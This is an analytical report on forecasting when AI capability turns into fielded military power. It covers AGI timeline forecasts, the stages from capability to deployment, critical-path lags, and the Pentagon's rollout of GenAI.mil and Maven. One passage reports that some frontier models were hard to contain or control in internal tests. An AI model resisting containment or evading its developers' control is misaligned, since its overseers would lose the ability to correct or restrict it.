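| Metaculus, 2026 | AI that passes a hard Turing test, an academic exam and a coding test, and can assemble a model car | Median of August 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of the desk tasks in every desk occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, experts' median is 2050, with the middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

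The table has no forecasts for expert-level cyber capability or for robots that can do most physical work. A forecaster can use the arrival date of AI that can do any remote job as the latest date for the cyber milestone, since such an AI can also hack. There is no similar limit for robots. The Metaculus question includes one robotic task, assembling a model Ferrari, but a robot that can do that might still be unable to do shipyard work.

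The expert panel's definition contains several conditions that may not matter to an armed force. The AI has to be on sale, but a government might get access to a model that a company doesn't sell. It has to be fairly cheap, but a navy would pay fifty times an analyst's salary for an AI that could find submarines. It also has to do well in every desk occupation, so weakness in one civilian profession would delay the milestone. This suggests that AI could be good enough for some military purposes well before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

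The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters have different expectations about AI, not only because they define the milestone differently. The Metaculus date is almost 18 years earlier than the experts' median, even though the Metaculus definition requires some robotics and the panel's requires none.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply in November, mainly because of a study by METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It also judged that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the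 report leaves out the evidence for this.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. Simple extrapolations put automated AI research between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, their full model gave a median of February 2027. All of their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although they urge the industry to do so. A military forecaster who expects governments or companies to intervene should use later dates.

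Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two objections. First, AI may have contributed less to the speed-up than METR thinks, since Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Second, Anthropic's staff seem to have overstated their gains when they reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, but the alternative was using an older model rather than losing AI entirely.

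His other objection matters more for military forecasts. The METR study is about AI that does AI research, and it contains no evidence on how soon such AI would lead to AI that is expert at everything else. Progress in other fields might have to wait for data that only those fields can provide. A new sonar, for example, has to be tested in the sea, while an idea in AI research can be tested in a data centre. This makes the 2027 date for automated research more credible than the 35–65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028. The length of the gap between the two would depend on takeoff speed.

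OpenAI's target is easy to confuse with the first row of the table. In September, OpenAI reported reaching its previous goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next system, targeted for March 2028, is supposed to advance research under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target in full and still need most of its staff.

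Forecasters' track record is a reason to treat the panel's dates as too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. What company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

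For example, the median expert in the panel's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The panel also answered six months before METR's study of Anthropic came out. Eighteen months of results are weak evidence about events decades away, so I would not move the panel's forecast from 2050 to 2027.

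### Medians, modes and long tails

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. They can be several years apart, and people often quote the mode as if it were the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

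Suppose a forecaster assigns these invented probabilities to AGI.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 27% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which the forecaster gives a 20% chance, and the median is 2030. The last two rows, the long right tail, hold almost half of the probability. A defence ministry that planned only for 2027 would probably be too early, but planning only for 2030 would ignore a 45% chance that AGI comes sooner.

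AGI forecasts tend to have this shape because a milestone can arrive only a little earlier than expected but decades later. The AI Futures Project gave another reason in a reply to a reader: computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by the time growth slows, each additional year brings less progress, so the remaining uncertainty spreads over a longer period.

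A phrase such as "as soon as next year" describes the early end of the distribution. The experts in Croxton's article think that superintelligence could arrive in 2027, which is compatible with a median of 2030 or later. Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to deny that superintelligence has a significant chance of arriving in 2027, but he also worries that some people now treat that as the expected case. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

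Some medians are also conditional. The expert panel's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the institute took the medians of two separate answers, but quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the experts' confidence.

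Forecasts also go out of date quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it likely in 2027. Even in his version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study had been below 4%. A military forecast should therefore state the month of the AI forecast it uses, and its range should probably be wider than that forecast's.

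### A rule for choosing the milestone

The forecaster should start from the earliest AI milestone that is sufficient for the chosen outcome. A milestone is sufficient if people could then reach the outcome by the chosen route without better AI. If the forecaster starts from an earlier milestone, part of the lag will be time spent waiting for AI to improve. If they start from a later one, they will ignore work that could already have begun.

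Expert-level cyber capability is the right milestone for forecasting an edge in cyber operations. A forecaster who started from AGI would add the time AI needs to learn unrelated skills such as architecture and animation.

The milestone is harder to choose for superiority in a theatre, because it depends on how the state plans to win. If the state plans to use a million drones and existing factories can make them, it may need only software that flies drones well, a narrower achievement than any of the five milestones. If it needs factories that run without human workers, the timeline should start when robots can do most physical work.

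The right milestone for forecasting a disarming strike depends on what the forecaster thinks prevents one today. Pimpale thinks the obstacle is cost and starts from AI that can do aerospace desk work. A forecaster who doubts that cheaper desk work would cut costs enough should start from robots, and one who thinks that finding every submarine would take scientific discoveries beyond the best human teams should start from superintelligence.

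The lag must be measured from the same milestone that the forecast date refers to. Suppose automated AI research arrives in 2027 and AI that can do any remote job arrives in 2029. If a navy would need eight years after the second milestone to field a new submarine-hunting drone in useful numbers, the drone is ready in 2037. Counting from 2027 gives the same answer if the lag is ten years. But a forecaster who adds the eight-year lag to 2027 gets 2035, which is two years too early.

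Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by adding the same eight years to the expert panel's 2050, which gives 2058. The panel's date is for AI that is on sale, fairly cheap and good at every desk job, but the navy's eight years might start from a single expensive system that is good at designing drones.

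## List the stages from AI capability to fielded forces

The eight-year figure for a submarine-hunting drone was invented. To make a real estimate, a forecaster has to ask what the navy would be doing during that time.

In *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lavelle (2025) describes the cycle behind new military equipment. Observations from the battlefield prompt ideas, scientists establish the underlying science, engineers design prototypes, testers check that they work, factories build the equipment and units receive it. Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, thinks skilled human thought is the scarcest input to every step today. Once AGI made it abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and data from combat.

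This cycle covers how equipment gets made. It assumes that the armed forces can use the AI, and it leaves out how people learn to fight with the equipment. A forecast needs to cover both, because a weapon counts as fielded only when trained units have it in useful numbers and can use it in war. Adding both to the cycle gives eight stages.

| Stage | What it produces | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
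| Access to the AI | Permission to use the AI, and secure computers to run it on | Companies that refuse some military uses; too few secure data centres |
| Military concept | A job for the AI and a way of fighting that uses it | Commanders who see it as an accessory to the weapons they know |
| Research | The scientific results that the weapon depends on | Laboratories and slow experiments |
| Design and prototype | A working example | Limits on weight, power and onboard computing |
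| Testing and approval | Evidence that it works, and permission to use it | Test ranges, testers and failed tests |
| Production | Enough copies to matter | Factories, components and skilled workers |
| Training and doctrine | People who know how and when to use it | Instructors, old habits and distrust |
| Fielding in numbers | Units that can fight with it and keep it working | Transport, spare parts, launchers and radio frequencies |

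### Where the stages get stuck

Most of the best recent examples come from Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight categories, including culture, bureaucracy and politics, which can delay any stage in the table.

Access is a problem because armed forces don't build the best AI themselves. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) points out that much of the technology comes from commercial companies. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When a company develops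 AGI, its country's army may not be free to use it for targeting.

An armed force can also own a technology for years without recognising its best use. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but wanted it mainly to launch spotter planes for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield. The US Army made a similar mistake from 2014, when it paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones and used the drones to scout for the pilots. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing,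 and kept the programme until 2025.

The research stage applies only if a weapon needs scientific knowledge that nobody has yet. An AI might propose a new alloy in an afternoon, but a laboratory would still have to make and measure it. The design then has to fit the weapon. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models that can run on a small onboard computer perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

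US law requires the military to test weapons under realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. With fewer testers, weapons may wait longer to be tested, or they may pass sooner and fail in the field. In the second case, the approval date would be a poor guide to when a weapon became usable.

Production depends on other industries. A maker of uncrewed ships told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with AI data centres for engines, because Caterpillar uses the same engines in the data centres' generators. An AI boom could therefore delay some of the weapons meant to use AI. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College thinks people exaggerate such bottlenecks. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he argues that American industry, once geared for war, could build hundreds of millions of drones without AGI, since Ukraine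 builds eight million a year with an economy 1/125 the size. But a large economy doesn't help much if factories can't get parts such as motors, and Ukraine relies on cheap Chinese parts that American rules keep out of US weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much.

Training and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) can delay the use of even a finished product. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, gave units drones but no new doctrine for using them. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update that had already been delivered and paid for, because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

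After these stages, a unit still has to keep its weapons working. Some larger drones in Ukraine take off from catapults, which are in short supply and break after about twenty launches. An army can therefore have many more drones than it can use.

### Series, parallel and the critical path

If one stage can't start until another has finished, their times add. If two stages run side by side, they take only as long as the longer one. In general:

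finish of a stage = latest finish among the stages it waits for + its own length

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent stages, and its length is the total time. Here are invented figures for a new drone.

| Stage | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototype | 12 | The start |
| Testing and approval | 6 | Design |
| Production | 18 | Testing |
| Training and doctrine | 12 | Design |
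| Fielding in numbers | 6 | Production and training |

The production chain takes 12 + 6 + 18 + 6 = 42 months, and the training chain takes 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 months. The force is ready when the longer chain ends, after 42 months. Adding every row would wrongly give 54 months.

If AI tutors cut training from twelve months to three, the total would still be 42 months, because the crews already had to wait a year for their drones. They would now wait 21 months.

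Suppose instead that AI cuts production from 18 months to three. The chain through production falls to 27 months, but the chain through training still takes 30, so saving 15 months in production makes the force ready only 12 months sooner, after 30 months. Adding the AI tutors now helps, because it cuts the total to 27 months. A forecaster therefore needs to know how long the other stages take to estimate how much time a faster stage would save.

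In ChinaTalk's interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said that the Royal Air Force doesn't expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040. Horowitz, the other interviewee, who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden, bet that armed forces underestimate how soon the AI will be good enough. But he thought they might be right about how long it takes to design and roll out a new aircraft. If so, an AI breakthrough in 2027 would bring the fighter forward only if it also sped up design, production or funding.

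Governments can shorten the path by starting a stage before the previous one is finished. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete. According to Steckler, engine problems then destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did.

A stage may also need to be repeated. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, had poor range and altitude performance until pilots' reports led engineers to fit a better engine. If a weapon needs three rounds of development, each with four months of design and two months of testing, it takes 18 months to develop. An AI that did the design instantly would cut this to six months, and saving more time would require quicker tests or fewer failures.

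### Four routes to a military advantage

Few military uses of AI need all eight stages in full. The table groups them into four routes.

| Stage | Software alone | Autonomy added to existing weapons | New weapons from known science | Weapons from new science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research | No | No | No | Yes |
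| Design and prototype | Software only | Software, sometimes an add-on part | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production | No | Add-on parts only | Yes | Yes |
| Training and doctrine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fielding in numbers | Installation | Installation or refit | Yes | Yes |

Cyber operations, planning and intelligence can improve through software alone. An American intelligence official said image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. These increases required no new aircraft. But a list of targets is useful only to a force that can hit them, and Joshi warned that an army with excellent AI could run out of weapons before it ran out of targets. In that case, the production stage still applies, but to missiles rather than AI.

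Adding autonomy to existing weapons also avoids most of the factory work. Horowitz notes that the MQ-9 Reaper, a large, remotely piloted American drone, would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it. Small drones may need an extra part, such as the $300 module sold by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which can keep a drone on target after jamming cuts off its pilot. AI can also shorten the training stage by making these weapons easier to use. Joshi said that average pilots in Ukraine hit their targets 15–20% of the time, and that AI guidance over the last few hundred metres raises this above 80% after about half an hour of training.

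A new weapon based on known science can skip the research stage but must still go through all the others. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, needed no new discoveries to make the American LUCAS attack drone because it copied Iran's Shahed, but it still had to build the drones.

Horowitz's examples of weapons from new science include aircraft materials that reflect less radar, batteries good enough for practical laser weapons, and new ways to sense submarines. He added that it is hard to predict which breakthroughs AGI would produce, or when. Most of the uncertainty in any forecast for this route will therefore come from the research stage.

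Some military outcomes require several routes at once. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike requires satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, so the strike becomes possible only when the last of these is ready. If any one of several routes would be enough, the forecaster should use the earliest date.

### Why organisations take so long to change

Every route includes a military concept, approval, and training and doctrine. These stages need little or no heavy industry, so it isn't obvious why they should be slow.

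In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) attribute the delay between AI capability and fielded forces to AI being a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the computer, has many uses, keeps improving, and pays off fully only when other things change around it. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. In the United States, the large gains didn't arrive until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions, once owners had given each machine its own motor and reorganised the factory.

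Ding and Dafoe find a similar delay in military adoption. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany's air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers feared it would let people on land give them orders.

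Submarines were a narrower technology from the same period, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them by 1913, little more than a decade after the first modern one. Russia's submarines were about as good as Britain's, but it fell far behind in electrical communications because it lacked the broad electrical industry they required. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces read Russian messages and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia's general backwardness can't fully explain its lag in communications, since it kept up in submarines.

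If AI follows electricity's timetable from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe concede in a footnote that adoption may be getting faster, since some evidence suggests that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity. They also warn against generalising from a single case. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding still argued that leadership depends more on spreading a technology than on inventing it.

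The electricity case is good evidence that adoption can take decades, but adding four decades to the date of AGI would be a mistake. Ding and Dafoe start counting when AI was still primitive, so their gestation period includes time in which the technology itself improves, and much of that improvement will be over when AGI arrives. They also stop counting only when a technology has spread across many military uses, but a state could gain an edge in one kind of operation much earlier. Britain, for example, used radio intelligence to great effect against German submarines long before every air force had good radios.

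Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory treats each innovation separately, predicting that a new way of fighting will spread slowly if it is expensive or requires an armed force to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book setting out the theory, describes how an innovation can make one of these demands without the other. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, so more states could get them as the cost fell. Suicide bombing was cheap, but a group had to reorganise around the deaths of its own members. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require extensive reorganisation, and the Soviet Union tried for decades to master them and failed.

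Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, object to Horowitz's terrorism case because it uses a group's age to measure its flexibility, and they think size would be a better measure. Horowitz admits that it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt an innovation until it has tried, so his theory is better at ranking innovations by difficulty than at forecasting adoption dates.

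The ranking is still useful, because it separates uses of AI that look technically similar. Project Maven was fairly easy to adopt because few officers built their careers on watching drone video. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, threatened to disrupt much more, and the US military didn't fund its production. Changes can be slow even when they involve no advanced technology and no powerful group stands to lose. For example, the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

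### Could AI do the adopting?

Unlike electricity, AI can explain to people how to use it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI is so general, and so similar to a human assistant, that people can fit it into their work with almost no preparation. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. It also argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that superintelligence could help overcome bureaucratic obstacles. The group concedes that factories and robots present more barriers but expects AI to help with those too.

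This objection is strong for staff work, because an officer with access to a good model can ask it to check a supply plan this afternoon. It is much weaker where somebody has to approve the system first, as with AI fitted to a torpedo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same split among civilians: programmers took up coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, while medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

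AI could draft doctrine, tutor crews and prepare test reports, but people would still have to make the decisions. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that moving about 0.05% of the defence budget to Replicator took more than 40 briefings to Congress. An AI could have written those briefings in a morning, but members would still have had to attend them and agree to the move.

Fear of losing might persuade leaders to adopt new weapons faster than AI would. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones as too crude, but accepted them when front-line units needed them to avoid losing ground. Steckler expects a total war between great powers to remove political obstacles first and bureaucratic ones soon after, while resistance from military culture lasts longer. A forecaster should therefore say whether the organisational stages happen in peace or war. They would probably be shorter in war, but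 the war might end before the new forces were ready.

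## Estimate how long armed forces take to adopt AI software

Software should be the quickest route from AI to military power, because nobody has to build a new weapon. But months can pass before officers get access to a new AI model, and they can then use it for years without their units fighting any differently. A forecaster can measure these delays separately by recording four dates for each model.

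| Date | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Laboratory date | The model works inside the company that trained it |
| Release date | The public can use it |
| Classified date | Military staff can use it on networks that carry secret information |
| Adoption date | Units fight differently because of it |

A unit such as a headquarters has reached the adoption date if switching off the AI would force it to bring back staff, software or procedures that it had given up, rather than only slow down tasks such as writing emails.

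AI forecasts can predict the timing of different events. Lifland and colleagues estimate when a laboratory will have automated AI research, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date is for a release.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target of deploying companies' latest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. In his AI strategy (2026) for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange this with the companies and required buyers to make it a primary criterion when choosing models.

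Hegseth also started seven projects. One develops AI agents (programs that do tasks on their own) to help plan and manage battles, and another is GenAI.mil, a website where military staff can use commercial chatbots. Project leaders had to show progress to the deputy secretary every month and hold a first demonstration with future users within six months. A Barrier Removal Board, which also met monthly, could waive any rule that Congress hadn't put into law. It could drop an internal contracting procedure, for example, but not the legal requirement for realistic weapons tests.

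Hegseth accepted that this would be risky. He wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend.

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy was its third AI strategy in about four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). It is therefore better evidence of what leaders want than of how fast the Pentagon can adopt AI.

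### What happened after the order

The Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with leading AI companies on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). GenAI.mil opened about five months later with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that ChatGPT would follow. By June, the launch was planned for early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described months of security testing before the launch.

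We can't compare those 203 days directly with the 30-day target. ChatGPT had been public since 2022, and much of the delay was probably the one-off work of setting up a secure version. OpenAI may now be able to swap in a new model within weeks. For a fair comparison, we would need to time a single model from its public release to its first day on a military network. Hegseth ordered monthly figures on deployment speed, but they go to the deputy secretary, so outsiders have to work from launch dates.

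ChatGPT's launch on the Pentagon's generative AI portal also didn't put it on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok, which launched there on the same day, were cleared only for sensitive unclassified information.

In May, the Pentagon made agreements for classified work with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* promised to help troops make decisions in complex operations, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how the military would use the tools. On 22 September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, still described spreading frontier models (the most advanced ones) to the secret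 and top-secret networks as a future step (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

The rollout therefore seems to have been incomplete nearly five months after the agreements. But a frontier model was already doing sensitive work before the rollout began. The intelligence official quoted earlier credited Anthropic's Claude with a fivefold rise in the number of targets the military could process. A well-connected office may have a model long before most people on the same network.

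The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to review how they buy AI and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff. Trump would have had little reason to order this if the Pentagon had been meeting Hegseth's target. New purchasing rules also take time to have any effect, since officials still have to buy something under them.

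### Disputes and withheld models

Officials said in December 2025 that Pentagon staff would soon get Claude through GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contracts that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, almost a year after the officials' announcement.

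Such a dispute does less harm when the military has good alternatives. In 2026 the Pentagon could turn to Google and OpenAI. If only one company had AGI, a similar dispute could delay every military use of it until one side gave way.

The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge. That should make a headquarters less likely to lose its AI during a war. But agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If one of those companies has the best model,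 the armed forces will have to use the next best.

Companies may also decide not to release their best models at all. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

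Hegseth's 30-day target starts at public release, so it can't be used to estimate when the military would adopt a withheld model. The government might negotiate private access and put the model to classified use before its release, or the model might never be released. But a commander would have good reason to refuse a model that its makers struggle to control. Even an accepted model needs secure computers to run on, which Mazol called one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

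### Accounts are not military power

Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using such tools in early 2025. This is fast growth for any organisation, but it does not mean that military strength has changed as fast.

Even the user counts are unreliable. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times as many as Mazol's near-daily users in September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than the total Mazol had given two days earlier. Some of these figures were probably out of date, and some probably counted everyone who had ever logged in.

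In May, the Pentagon reported that 1.3 million people had used the site and sent "tens of millions" of prompts over five months. If that means between 20 and 90 million prompts, the average user sent between three and fourteen a month. Many people must have tried it once or twice and then stopped.

Much of the work is also far from any battlefield. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and staff can use the military version of ChatGPT to fill out travel forms. If half a million people each saved one hour of an eight-hour day, the Pentagon would gain the equivalent of 62,500 full-time workers. That would be very valuable, but it would affect a war only if those people spent the saved time on something like getting damaged ships back to sea sooner.

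The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product descended from Project Maven, is much closer to the fighting. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October, but this too refers to accounts rather than actual use.

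*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This is less conspicuous but better evidence of adoption, because units that have given up the older systems would have trouble working without Maven.

Google was already working on Maven in 2018, but the deputy defence secretary didn't order officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget, until March 2026. The technology improved enormously over those eight years, so the gap doesn't measure institutional delay alone. But it does show that an AI project with money, senior support and a clear military use can take most of a decade to become routine.

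### AI in operations

Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He didn't say how many they would have struck without it.

The intelligence official's figures for how many targets the military could process allow a rough check.

| Method | Targets a day | Targets in 38 days |
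|---|---|---|
| Before image recognition | Under 100 | Under 3,800 |
| With image recognition | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| With Claude added | 5,000 | 190,000 |

If these rates are right, the campaign did not need Claude to keep its pace, though it may have needed image recognition. Without Claude, the military could process almost three times as many targets as it struck, so a shortage of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting probably limited the pace. The comparison is rough, because planners prepare many targets before a war starts and the two officials may have counted different things.

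The number of targets struck also measures effort rather than success. Stanley himself said the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not yet at connecting its supply chains, and he doubted they were ready for a campaign lasting months or years. A headquarters may therefore adopt AI for targeting long before it does for logistics.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 had a clearer result. American officials told Reuters that about ten aircraft had been destroyed. Ukraine's security service said that some drones used AI to complete their missions after losing their signal. But public accounts don't separate the hits by AI-guided drones from those by piloted ones, and much of the success came from hiding the drones in lorries near the bases. Public evidence doesn't show how much AI contributed to the result of either operation.

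There are no public figures for China's armed forces comparable to the GenAI.mil and Maven counts. The best evidence comes from purchasing documents. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from the Chinese military that year had mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek, which suggests that Chinese arms makers can get new models quickly. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military unit can run one on a closed network without negotiating with the company. But a tender is only a request to buy, and showing a vehicle at a launch event doesn't mean that any unit has been trained to use it, so we can't tell from either whether China's armed forces adopt AI faster than America's.

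American adoption may also become harder to follow. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name doesn't mean anyone has built superintelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now lists only its two most senior officials. An anonymous source said that the Maven programme director appointed in August had already left, and Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't say who was running the programme.

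### A range for each gap

These ranges are for the United States. They are judgements, because nobody has published a good measurement of any of the gaps.

| Gap | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory date to release date | 1–12 months, or never | OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it; companies now withhold some models |
| Release date to classified date | 1–18 months | The target is one month, but the companies hired in July 2025 were still waiting for wide classified use 14 months later |
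| Classified date to adoption date | 1–8 years | Maven's users doubled within nine months in wartime, but the project took about eight years to become routine |

The classified date is when the staff who need the model have ordinary access to it, though a specialist team could start using it within days. Similarly, the adoption date is when most units that do a particular job have adopted the model, rather than when the first headquarters does.

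The last gap has the widest range because it depends so much on the job. A targeting staff at war that already uses Maven might adopt a better model in a year. The long end of that range is more plausible in peacetime, and for uses that would take decisions away from senior officers, which Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts will meet the most resistance.

This example uses invented figures within these ranges. An AI that can do any remote job starts working in a laboratory in January 2029. The company releases it four months later, in May. It reaches the classified networks eight months after that, in January 2030. Most targeting staffs have reorganised around it by January 2032, two years later. The total lag is three years, but getting access takes only one of them. Meeting the 30-day target would save seven months.

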